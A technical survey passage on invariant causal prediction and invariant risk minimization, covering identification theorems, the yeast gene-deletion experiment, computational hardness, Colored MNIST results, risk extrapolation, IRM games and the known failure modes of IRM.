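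Someone with a single dataset can sometimes divide it into environments. The target must not affect the dividing variable, for instance because that variable came earlier. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American high-school pupils, where the target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from the nearest four-year college, and assumed that this distance does not affect the target directly. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of inputs, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero: a high test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. Both findings are plausible, but Peters and colleagues had no way to check them.

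To identify a cause, ICP also needs environments in which a change to that cause alters the target's distribution. The two regions that differ only in their gauge don't meet this condition. The river's level has the same distribution in both, so the empty subset passes and ICP outputs nothing. Intervening on an effect of the target, as the change of gauge does, can only rule out that effect as a cause.

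Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, ICP identifies exactly the parents, given unlimited data, under any one of these conditions:

- For each variable other than Y, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value different from its usual mean.
- For each variable other than Y, some environment changes the noise of that variable alone, by rescaling or shifting it.
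- A single extra environment changes the noise of all the variables other than Y at once, each by its own independent random amount.

The requirement about the mean is there because effects can cancel. Suppose that Y = X2 + X3 + noise and X3 = −X2 + noise, so that X2 raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through X3. Both inputs normally have mean zero. If one environment fixes X2 at zero, another fixes X3 at zero, and the noise terms of X2 and X3 have the same distribution, then Y has the same distribution in every environment. The empty subset therefore passes, even though Y has two causes and the interventions covered both.

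Such exact cancellation is a coincidence, and the conditions in the list are stronger than ICP usually needs. Peters and colleagues also show that, for almost all values of the coefficients, one intervention can be enough if it acts on the "youngest" parent. This is a parent that doesn't influence any of the others, and every other parent must directly influence it. In the example, a change in the rain was enough because rain is the river's only parent.

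### More than one invariant set

Sets other than the parents can also pass the invariance test. By the causal Markov condition, if the target doesn't affect a variable, adding that variable to the parents doesn't change the prediction. For example, if air pressure affects the river only through rain, then rain and air pressure together predict the river equally well in every region, and air pressure gets a coefficient of zero.

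Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that under two conditions the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The parents are then the smallest invariant set. The first condition, which Patel calls parent activation, is that the environments differ enough that no set missing a parent is invariant. The second, descendant activation, is that they differ enough that no set containing an effect is invariant.

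Each river example violates one of these conditions. When only the gauge changes, the empty set passes, so parent activation fails. When only the rain changes, the set containing rain and gauge passes, so descendant activation fails. ICP still gave the right answer in the second case because its output depends only on parent activation. If every passing set contains all the parents, and the parents form a passing set, the variables common to all passing sets are the parents.

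Descendant activation matters when choosing a predictor. In the two regions with ordinary gauges, the rule that uses rain and gauge passes every test. Someone who wanted the most accurate passing rule would choose it, although it fails when the gauge is reversed. Agreement across the recorded environments therefore doesn't distinguish causes from effects that were not disturbed in those environments.

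Patel checked these results on eight random models with eight inputs, three of them parents. Sets made of the parents plus one variable that the target doesn't affect passed between 92% and 100% of the time. With 500 observations, the parents passed and no smaller set did in only 38% of the models, but this rose to 88% with 2,000 observations. Eight models give only rough percentages, but the parents are clearly not the only invariant set.

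Other methods require different changes. Montagna and Locatello's *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (2026) proves that a baseline and two further environments are enough to recover the entire causal diagram, even if the equations are nonlinear. The proof assumes that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, that the noise can be computed from the observed variables, and that the equations stay the same while the noise distributions shift.

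The idea is easiest to see with a cause X1 and an effect X2:

1. In each environment, take the logarithm of the data's density and measure its slope in the direction of X2.
2. Subtract the slope in another environment from the slope in the baseline. What remains is a factor that comes from the equation for X2, multiplied by a factor that comes from the shift in its noise.
3. Do this for both of the further environments and divide one result by the other. The equation is the same everywhere, so its factor cancels.

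The ratio depends only on the noise in X2, so it is independent of X1. The same calculation in the direction of X1 gives a ratio that depends on the noise in both variables, so it is not independent of X2. This asymmetry shows which variable is the cause.

The theorem requires every noise term to shift, including the target's, while ICP requires the target's noise to stay the same, so no dataset can satisfy both methods' assumptions. The original river example fits neither method, because the river's noise changes between the regions but the gauge's does not. Montagna and Locatello support their theorem with synthetic data, but do not establish how much of the diagram can be identified when only some noise terms shift.

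### Deleting genes in yeast

The largest experiment in the paper by Peters and colleagues uses measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consists of 160 samples of unmodified yeast, and the other consists of 1,479 strains that each lack a single gene.

The deletions can also be used to check ICP's answers. If ICP names gene A as a cause of gene B, and there is a strain without A, one can look at B's activity in that strain. Peters and colleagues counted the claim as correct if that activity fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its range in unmodified yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so random guesses would be correct at that rate.

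To keep the test data out of the predictions, they divided the deletions into three groups and looked for each gene's effects using only the two groups that did not contain its deletion. They also left out the strain in which the target gene was missing, since that deletion is an intervention on the target. For each target, they used a screening method to pick ten candidate causes, then tested subsets of at most three of them with Method II. The significance level was 0.01 divided by 1,479. They discarded a target if none of its subsets fitted well, and they kept only the results that contained a single gene.

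ICP produced eight pairs that could be checked against the deletions, and six were correct. With random guessing, the chance of getting more than four of eight right is less than one in a thousand. Two other causal discovery methods got two right among their eight highest-ranked pairs, and rankings by plain correlation got one or two. ICP's score varied with the details of the analysis but never came near random guessing. Five of eight pairs were correct with a different screening method, and nine of 21 were correct with a looser standard for a good fit.

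This is good evidence that invariance carries causal information in real data, but not that the error control worked as intended. The significance level was meant to keep the chance of any false claim at about 1%, and two of the eight claims failed the check. Peters and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including nonlinear relations, hidden variables, deletions that disturbed other parts of the network, and measurement noise that made a true effect look false. The check is also more lenient than the theorem in counting indirect effects as correct.

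The experiment also shows how cautious the method is. More than 800,000 pairs met the criterion for an effect, and ICP made eight claims.

Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2018), in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, call this conservative behavior very appealing, but they also defend a long-standing skepticism about discovering causes from data alone. They worry that an analyst usually can't validate the output with the data at hand, and that the assumptions may be badly wrong about the system that produced the data. Yeast is unusual because experimenters had already deleted the genes, so the output could be checked.

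### When the assumptions fail

An intervention that changes the target's own equation in even one environment violates ICP's central assumption. In general, no subset of the predictors then predicts the target the same way in every environment. If there are enough data to reject every subset, ICP identifies no causal predictors and so avoids a false conclusion. Peters and colleagues also describe a version for cases where the target's equation may have changed in a few unknown environments. It accepts a subset that is invariant in all but a preset number of environments.

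Hidden variables are more troublesome because they can make ICP's output wrong. Suppose that rain increases the flow of a tributary, the tributary raises the river, and unmeasured groundwater feeds both. The environments are regions that differ only in their rain. At a given tributary flow, the drier region must have more groundwater, so its river is higher, and the tributary alone fails the invariance test. Rain alone passes, and so does rain together with the tributary. ICP therefore outputs rain, which is only an indirect cause of the river's height.

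Peters and colleagues prove that such errors are limited: barring exact cancellations, and with unlimited data, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of the target, never its effects. This guarantee is more useful for finding causes than for building a predictor that transfers, because a prediction from an indirect cause can fail in a new environment.

One version of ICP allows for hidden common causes. It requires only that some choice of coefficients gives residuals with the same distribution in every environment, not that the residuals be independent of the inputs. The theorem still holds if the differences between environments affect neither the hidden variables nor the target directly. But ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients. For general interventions, Peters and colleagues suggest searching a grid of possible values, and the search time grows exponentially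 with the number of inputs.

ICP also does not require a linear equation. It can compare the whole distribution of Y given the subset, at input values that two environments share, and the theorem and its proof carry over unchanged. Heinze-Deml and colleagues developed this nonlinear extension in 2018. The theorem still requires a valid test, which is harder to find without linearity.

Patel shows that a nonlinear test of invariance can easily reject the true parents. He ran five designs of such a test on simulated data where the parents are invariant by construction, so every rejection of them is an error. The target error rate was 5%. One natural design rejected the parents about half the time under two of the three types of equation, and another rejected them almost always. Patel's preferred design had error rates between 6% and 9%. The problem is that interventions shift the inputs, so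 the environments cover different ranges. A test that doesn't compare observations with similar inputs can then reject invariance even when the relation is the same. ICP needs environments that differ, but large differences make the test less reliable.

The proof requires that the test reject the target's true set of parents with probability at most α, but it allows for any other testing error. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, Patel found that the output contained an average of 0.38 false causes per run with 1,000 observations and none with 2,000.

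### The cost of searching

When its output is not empty, the basic version of ICP has to test every subset of the inputs. A set of p inputs has 2ᵖ subsets, which is 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. The search can stop immediately if the empty subset passes, since the output must then be empty.

Peters and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The user can assume there are at most a few parents, and a limit of three reduces the 20-input search to 1,351 subsets. The user can also screen the inputs first with a standard regression method. If screening keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The yeast experiment needed both shortcuts. With at most three genes per subset, each target had about 39 billion possible subsets before screening and 176 after.

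A faster algorithm for the general problem probably doesn't exist. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version with two environments, a linear model, and exactly known variances and covariances, so there is no sampling noise. The problem is to decide whether some non-empty subset of inputs has best regression coefficients that are nonzero and identical in the two environments.

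They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a question about invariant subsets. In 3SAT, one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given formula true. Checking one assignment is easy, as is computing the best coefficients for one subset. The difficulty is finding the right assignment or subset among exponentially many.

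The problem remains hard even when the environments are informative enough to determine the correct answer. Gu and colleagues also show that, in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable prediction error, even with an approximate answer, unless problems believed to be hard can be solved quickly. In ordinary regression, by contrast, fast approximations for choosing a few relevant variables predict well under mild conditions.

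The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for datasets with helpful structure. Gu and colleagues propose one that fits a regression to the pooled data and penalizes each input by how much including it makes predictions vary between environments. It recovers the causal coefficients with a moderate amount of computation if the variables have a suitable simple structure.

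Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, address both the size of the search and the frequent empty outputs. For each subset, they compare how well one relation shared by all environments explains the target with how well a separate relation for each environment does. If the subset is invariant, the two do about equally well. Combining this comparison with a prior gives a probability for every subset, and these probabilities show how likely each variable is to belong to the invariant set. When ICP outputs nothing because two passing subsets share no variables, the Bayesian version shows how much support each subset has.

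The exact calculation still goes through all the subsets, so they also developed an approximation that adjusts one probability per variable instead. They ran it on all 6,169 candidate genes in the yeast data without screening them first, and report that it made more accurate predictions than the existing methods, which needed screening.

Their main theorem is that the probability concentrates on the true invariant set as the data and the number of environments grow, assuming there is only one invariant set. Patel's result implies that this assumption fails whenever the inputs include a variable that is neither a parent nor an effect of the target. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the probability then spreads over all the invariant sets. The theorem also applies only in the limit of unlimited data, whereas ICP's bound on false claims holds for any amount of data if the test is valid.

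## How does invariant risk minimization work?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) chooses among variables that someone has already defined and measured. This suits rainfall or gene activity, but not photographs, because a single pixel has no useful causal meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues objected to this limitation, to ICP's exponential search time, and to its requirement that the target's noise stay the same. They therefore developed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which lets a model build its own features from raw inputs.

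### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input x into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction, w(Φ(x)). In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even when the target is a number.

They say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w is optimal in all of them at once. In other words, no other classifier using the same features has a lower expected error in any of the environments. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the optimal classifier is a conditional mean, so the definition requires that

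E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

be the same in every environment, for every feature value h that occurs in all of them. The noise around that mean may differ.

In the river example, a representation that keeps only the rain meets this requirement because the best coefficient is 1 in both regions, while one that keeps only the gauge doesn't because its best coefficient differs between regions. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries where 80% and 90% of the cow pictures show green pasture. A green background is stronger evidence for a cow in one country than in the other, while the animal's shape could be equally strong evidence in both.

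A representation that ignores the input and always gives the same output can also be invariant, so the objective has to reward accuracy too:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ over training environments e of Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Here Rᵉ is the expected error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w.

A simpler idea is to minimize the largest error over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors. In the river example, this gives the rule fitted to the stormy region, which relies on the gauge as much as the rule from ordinary training does.

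*Against All Likelihood* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It gives the example of a training corpus that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" many times. Repetition makes the sentence likely but not true, and the paper's test for truth is whether a statement is invariant across channels of information.

### From the objective to IRMv1

The objective has two levels because its constraint contains a separate training problem for each environment. Solving these problems every time Φ changes is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation, IRMv1, for linear classifiers.

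They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σ over e of [ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much that counts. The natural choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, but this works badly. Suppose the features are the rain X1 and a scaled gauge reading c · X2, and w is (1, 0), which uses only the rain. Setting c to zero removes the gauge. At any other c, the best classifier undoes the scaling by dividing the gauge's coefficient by c, and in the calm region the squared distance is

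(100/121) · (1 + 1/c²)

This is 1.65 at c = 1 and 83.5 at c = 0.1, but zero at c = 0. Gradient descent that starts from c = 1 would increase c, moving away from the solution.

The division by c comes from a matrix inversion in the formula for least-squares coefficients. The best coefficients satisfy E[ΦΦᵀ] w = E[ΦY], where Φ now stands for the vector of features. Arjovsky and colleagues drop the inversion and measure how badly w violates this equation:

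D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ] w − E[ΦY]‖²

This is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example it equals 100c² in the calm region and 400c² in the stormy one, and both decrease smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

Training could shrink this penalty toward zero without changing the model's predictions. For example, dividing all the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by a million. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w and train only Φ. This doesn't limit what the model can predict, since Φ can absorb any invertible change to w.

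They also prove that w can be the single number 1. For a linear predictor with coefficients v and a convex error, v is an invariant predictor if and only if

vᵀ ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment e

This means that no environment's error would fall if one multiplied all the predictions by a common factor. Φ can therefore output the prediction itself, and the penalty only needs to check the factor. For squared error the penalty is proportional to the squared derivative of the error with respect to w, which also makes sense for other losses. The result is IRMv1:

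minimize over Φ: Σ over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

In the river example, the rule from ordinary training would have less error in the calm region if its predictions were scaled down slightly, and less error in the stormy region if they were scaled up slightly. The derivative is about 0.59 in the calm region and −0.59 in the stormy one, so both regions add to the rule's penalty.

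One can work out exactly which rules pay no penalty. For a rule that predicts a · X1 + b · X2, the condition is

a² + 2ab + 2b² + b²/s − a − 2b = 0

at both s = 10 and s = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b²/20 = 0, so b = 0, and then a must be 0 or 1. Only two rules satisfy both equations: predicting Y by the rain, and always guessing the average. The rain rule has half the error of the other, so the full objective selects it.

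With a finite λ, training trades off prediction error against the invariance penalty. The table shows the rule that minimizes the IRMv1 objective in the river example with unlimited data.

| λ | Coefficient of rain | Coefficient of gauge | Error in the calm region | Error there after the gauge is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 73.6 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 26.6 |
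| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The gauge's coefficient shrinks slowly as λ grows, roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1/λ, so IRMv1 needs a very large λ here. The sample code published with Arjovsky and colleagues' paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

The penalty also must be estimated from random batches of data. Squaring one noisy estimate of the derivative would add the variance of the noise to the penalty, so the method multiplies estimates from two separate batches, and their product is correct on average. The penalty is not convex even in the linear case, so the outcome can depend on where training starts.

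### When invariance in training carries over

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor that is invariant in the training environments will, under certain conditions, be invariant in all of them. This is Theorem 9 of their paper, and it covers linear models. Its setting is

Y = γ · Z1 + noise

X = S(Z1, Z2)

where Z1 and Z2 are hidden and only X is observed. The coefficients γ are the same in every environment, and the noise has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 can be related to Z1 and to the noise in any way, and that relation can change between environments. S is a fixed linear scrambling from which Z1 can be recovered. In the river example, Z1 would be the rain and Z2 the gauge, but the observer would have two instruments that each record a mixture of both. ICP can't handle this case by choosing variables, because every recorded variable contains some of the gauge.

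The theorem has two requirements, which depend on the number of dimensions d of X and on the rank r of the representation, meaning how many independent features it keeps. There must be more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and they must be diverse. To define diversity, take any nonzero vector x and compute for each environment

qₑ = E[X Xᵀ] x − E[X · noise]

The environments are diverse enough if these vectors span more than d − r dimensions for every x. Except in trivial cases, two random halves of one dataset fail this test because both give the same vector.

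The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the learned rule is invariant in the training environments but differs from the true rule, and let x be the difference between their coefficients.
2. Because the learned rule is optimal on its features in every training environment, Φ must send every qₑ to zero.
3. A matrix of rank r can send only a space of d − r dimensions to zero.
4. The vectors span more than d − r dimensions, which is a contradiction, so the difference must be zero.

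The theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph, or any particular type of intervention, unlike the identification results for ICP. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that almost every choice of input covariances meets the diversity condition. Environments may still only just meet it, and these could be hard to tell apart with limited data.

For an image of 784 pixels, the theorem requires more than 1,567 environments if the representation has one feature, and more than 394 if it has 392 features. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. In the river example it requires more than three, although the calculation above shows that two are enough.

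They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models. Their idea was that each environment's constraint would remove one degree of freedom from the possible representations, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant one. But they could not state a nonlinear version of the diversity condition and show that it almost always holds. They also admit that a penalty designed for linear classifiers can miss failures of invariance. For example, a representation that always outputs zero has a penalty of zero even where zero is a bad guess, because multiplying zero by any factor changes nothing. The error term rules out that case, but they left open whether other non-invariant predictors can keep both terms low.

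*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proved a nonlinear guarantee for a different method. The method reconstructs the hidden variables with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, then uses independence tests to find the ones that cause the target, and fits a predictor to those. The guarantee requires unlimited data, no unobserved common causes, a fixed function from the hidden variables to the observations, and hidden variables whose distribution belongs to a particular broad family.

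Lu and colleagues tested their method on a version of the three-variable example in which a random neural network turned the cause and the effect into ten observed variables. The noise in the effect had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 100 in the test environment. The average squared error in the test environment was 28 for their method, 150 for IRM and 221 for ordinary training. None of the methods transferred, since the target has a variance of 1 and always guessing its average would give an error of about 1.

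### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They constructed each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Color the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the color with a probability that depends on the environment.

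The color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A model that recognizes digits perfectly and ignores color is right 75% of the time in all three. A model that uses only color is right 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training therefore favors color, and the difference between 80% and 90% is the only evidence in the training data that color is unreliable.

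The table shows the accuracy of small neural networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM closed most of the gap between ordinary training and a model that never sees color. The remaining shortfall of about six points may come from differences between environments at extreme network outputs. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each output value, the curves for the different environments nearly matched except at the extremes, where examples are few and small differences are hard to detect.

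Colored MNIST is well suited to IRM because Arjovsky and colleagues built the method's assumption into the data. The relation between shape and label is the same everywhere, while the relation between color and label already varies in training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, says that IRM's success depends on this assumption. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that a method that matches the distribution of features within each label could in principle do equally well on Colored MNIST, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment.

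The results are also sensitive to the details of training. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, repeated the experiment and got an average test accuracy of 62.8% for IRM. The standard deviation across runs was 9.6 points, compared with 2.5 in the original.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, found that the timing of the penalty matters a great deal, and they got the best results by increasing its weight after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong from the start, it pushes the network toward a constant output before it has learned any useful features. If the increase comes too late, the network has memorized the training examples, so the errors and their gradients are close to zero and the penalty has little effect. Through this memorization, ordinary training alone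 eventually made the IRMv1 penalty very small without making the model invariant. They suggest increasing the penalty when the network begins to overfit, which one can detect without test data. They based this advice on the Colored MNIST runs and did not check it on another task.

### Holding other quantities constant

Several related methods also compare environments but require a different quantity to stay the same. The choice of quantity matters even in the river example. The table shows which rule each requirement selects there, given unlimited data from the two original regions.

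| What must be the same in every environment | Method | Rule selected |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the residuals | ICP | none, because every subset fails |
| Distribution of the features | Domain adaptation | always guess the average |
| Best classifier for the features | IRM and IRM games | rain, with coefficient 1 |
| Expected error | Risk extrapolation | gauge, with coefficient 1 |

Domain adaptation methods look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. Every combination of rain and gauge varies more in the stormy region than in the calm one, so these methods have to discard them all. Arjovsky and colleagues say this enforces the wrong type of invariance, because the distribution of a true cause can change between environments.

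Risk extrapolation, introduced by Krueger and colleagues, requires the expected error to be the same. Its simplest version, V-REx, adds the variance of the errors to the usual objective:

minimize Σ over e of Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

where m is the number of training environments and β sets the weight of the variance. On Colored MNIST, a rule based on color is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. V-REx accepts the higher error in exchange for equality. Its test accuracy was 68.7%, about the same as IRM's, with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM.

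Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, equal errors are enough to recover the causal coefficients if the environments include three different interventions on each input, each fixing the input at a constant value. For any wrong rule, the values that would keep the error unchanged solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, so a third value must change the error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead minimizes a high quantile of the error across environments. As the quantile approaches the maximum, the method converges to the most accurate predictor whose error is the same in every environment, if one exists.

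Risk extrapolation assumes that the noise in the target doesn't change, and the river example violates this assumption. The rain rule's error is twice as large in the stormy region as in the calm one, while predicting Y by the gauge reading has an error of 1 in both. Requiring equal errors therefore selects the gauge reading, an effect of Y, instead of the rain, its cause. Krueger and colleagues found the same failure in simulations and in their analysis of this model. They tried to correct for it by subtracting a separate baseline from each environment's error, but this did not help.

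Risk extrapolation has an advantage under covariate shift, where the raw input already satisfies IRM's constraint and IRM does nothing beyond ordinary training. Equalizing errors across environments can still make a limited model pay more attention to rare inputs. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades also differed between the training environments, and V-REx, a form of risk extrapolation, beat IRM on all of them. They also tried 340 random settings for each method at each level of shift. Under strong shift, no IRM setting did better than guessing, and only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the V-REx settings did in the three versions, so V-REx can work in these cases but only with a well-chosen setting.

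IRM games, developed by Ahuja and colleagues, keep IRM's requirement but enforce it by giving each environment its own classifier and predicting with the average of them all. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the error in its own environment. At equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the error in its environment.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose that in some environment a classifier w′ has lower error than the average. With n environments, one could replace that environment's classifier by n · w′ minus the sum of all the others. The average would then be w′, so the original point was not an equilibrium. The proof works for nonlinear classifiers, as long as sums and multiples of classifiers are allowed. However, it only establishes invariance in the training environments.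 Lu and colleagues point out that the guarantee for unseen environments still requires linear models.

Training in turns is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. On a version of the task with pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the model relied on color, and 75%, when it mostly didn't. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This makes sense only if lower training accuracy means less reliance on color, which they knew because they had added the color themselves.

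On the clothing pictures, the two versions of the game reached test accuracies of 69% and 70%, compared with 55% for IRM, and their results varied less between runs. On Colored MNIST they reached 60% and 49%, compared with 63% for IRM. On a third dataset, made of simple colored shapes, both versions and IRM scored between 48% and 52%, which is no better than guessing, although 75% was possible.

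## When does invariant risk minimization fail?

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a linear model, many diverse environments, unlimited data and a label identifying each example's environment. Few datasets meet these conditions, and in practice people minimize the IRMv1 penalty instead of solving the exact problem. Later papers studied what happens when the conditions are dropped one at a time. IRM often does no better than ordinary training, and in one simple example its linear version does worse.

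### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed a model of classification with hidden features:

y ← +1 or −1, with fixed probabilities

z_c ← μ_c · y + noise with variance σ_c²

z_e ← μ_e · y + noise with variance σ_e²

x ← f(z_c, z_e)

The features z_c have the same relation to the label y in every environment. The d features z_e have means μ_e and noise variance σ_e² that differ between environments. The learner sees only x = f(z_c, z_e), but f loses no information about the hidden features. The right rule uses z_c and ignores z_e.

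If f is linear and there are more than d training environments, then under mild conditions every informative linear solution that meets IRM's requirement ignores z_e. With d or fewer environments, some linear solution uses z_e, meets the requirement exactly, and has a lower training error than the right rule, so IRM selects a wrong rule even with unlimited data.

A false invariant feature can arise from a combination of features that are not invariant themselves. Suppose that two features of the background, greenness and cloud cover, each have independent noise of variance 1. In country A, their averages for cows are 3 and 1, and in country B they are 1 and 3. Camels have the same averages with the opposite sign. Neither feature is invariant, since greenness is better evidence in A and cloud cover is better evidence in B. But their sum has average 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries,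 with variance 2, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both.

The sum alone identifies the animal 99.8% of the time. Suppose the animal's shape has average 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with noise of variance 1. Shape alone is then right 84% of the time. IRM selects the rule that combines shape with the sum, which is right 99.9% of the time in both countries but about 1% of the time in a third country where the cows' averages are −3 and −1.

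The general construction requires a weighted sum of the environment-dependent features whose average is proportional to its noise variance in every environment. This gives one linear equation per environment and one unknown weight per feature. The equations have a solution if there are no more environments than features and the averages are linearly independent. The example would fail with an additional training country with averages 2 and 1, because no weighting of the two features would work in all three countries.

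In Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, the number of environments required depends on the dimension of the raw input, which is why it is so large for an image. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, it depends only on the number of features that vary with the environment. If ten numbers describe everything about the backgrounds that changes, eleven environments are enough. Their result also shows that ten are too few, whereas the earlier theorem gives no such lower bound.

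In simulations with three invariant and six environment-dependent features, a classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the others as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ordinary training and failed just as badly when that relation was reversed, although it occasionally found the right rule with exactly six. With seven or more, it came close to the right rule. Training was unstable, and without careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate, IRM often collapsed to the solution of ordinary training.

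Risk extrapolation, which requires errors rather than classifiers to be equal across environments, doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the combined rule has the same error in countries A and B, so its penalty is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there are too few environments and they all have the same noise variance.

### Nonlinear models

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether enough diverse environments would also suffice for nonlinear models, and Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a counterexample. In each environment, the environment-dependent features form one cluster of points for each label, centred at μ_e and −μ_e. Taking the noise variance as 1, they build a predictor in three steps:

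1. Draw a ball of radius √(εd) around each cluster's centre, where ε is a number greater than 1.
2. For inputs inside any of these balls, use only the invariant features.
3. For all other inputs, use every feature, with the coefficients from ordinary training.

The balls contain almost all the training data because of how noise behaves in many dimensions. If d is 1,000, a point's distance from the centre of its cluster is about √1000, or 31.6, and it rarely differs from this by more than 2. With ε = 1.5 the radius is 38.7. The theorem bounds the share of training data outside the balls by

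exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

For d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this share is exp(−31.25), or about 3 in 10¹⁴, so the predictor matches the right rule on essentially every training example. Its IRMv1 penalty is on the order of that share squared, about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, times a factor that grows with d and with the squared distance of the centres from zero. The penalty would be negligible even with the weight of 100,000 in Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that distinguishing the two predictors would take exponentially many samples.

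Now suppose that a test environment shifts each of the 1,000 features by one standard deviation. Its centre is then 31.6 away from the old one, and its points are about √2000, or 44.7, away from the old centre. They lie outside the old ball, and if the other balls are as far away, the predictor behaves like ordinary training on nearly every test input. The theorem itself asks for a larger shift. If the new centre is at least (√ε + δ) · √d from every training centre, the share of test inputs that still fall inside a ball is at most

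q = 2E / (√π · δ) · exp(−δ²)

where E is the number of training environments. With two environments and δ = 2, q is about 2%, and the required distance is about 102, or 3.2 standard deviations per feature.

If the relation between the environment-dependent features and the label also reverses, the predictor's error can exceed 97.5% minus q. This also requires the coefficients from ordinary training to work reasonably well in each training environment, and the reversed centre to be a large enough negative combination of the training centres and lie far from all of the balls. An exact reversal of one training environment doesn't qualify, because its clusters land in the balls around μ_e and −μ_e, where the predictor uses only the invariant features.

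The bound is also weak in low dimensions. With ten environment-dependent features and ε = 1.5, it allows up to 73% of the training data to lie outside the balls. A larger ε lowers that share, but the test environment must then be further away.

The theorem proves that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, but not that training a neural network would find one. The predictor also has to switch abruptly between two behaviors at the edge of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. But the example does rule out a general guarantee for nonlinear models based only on low error and a low penalty. The problem would disappear if the training environments covered all the likely test environments, but Rosenfeld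 and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then do just as well.

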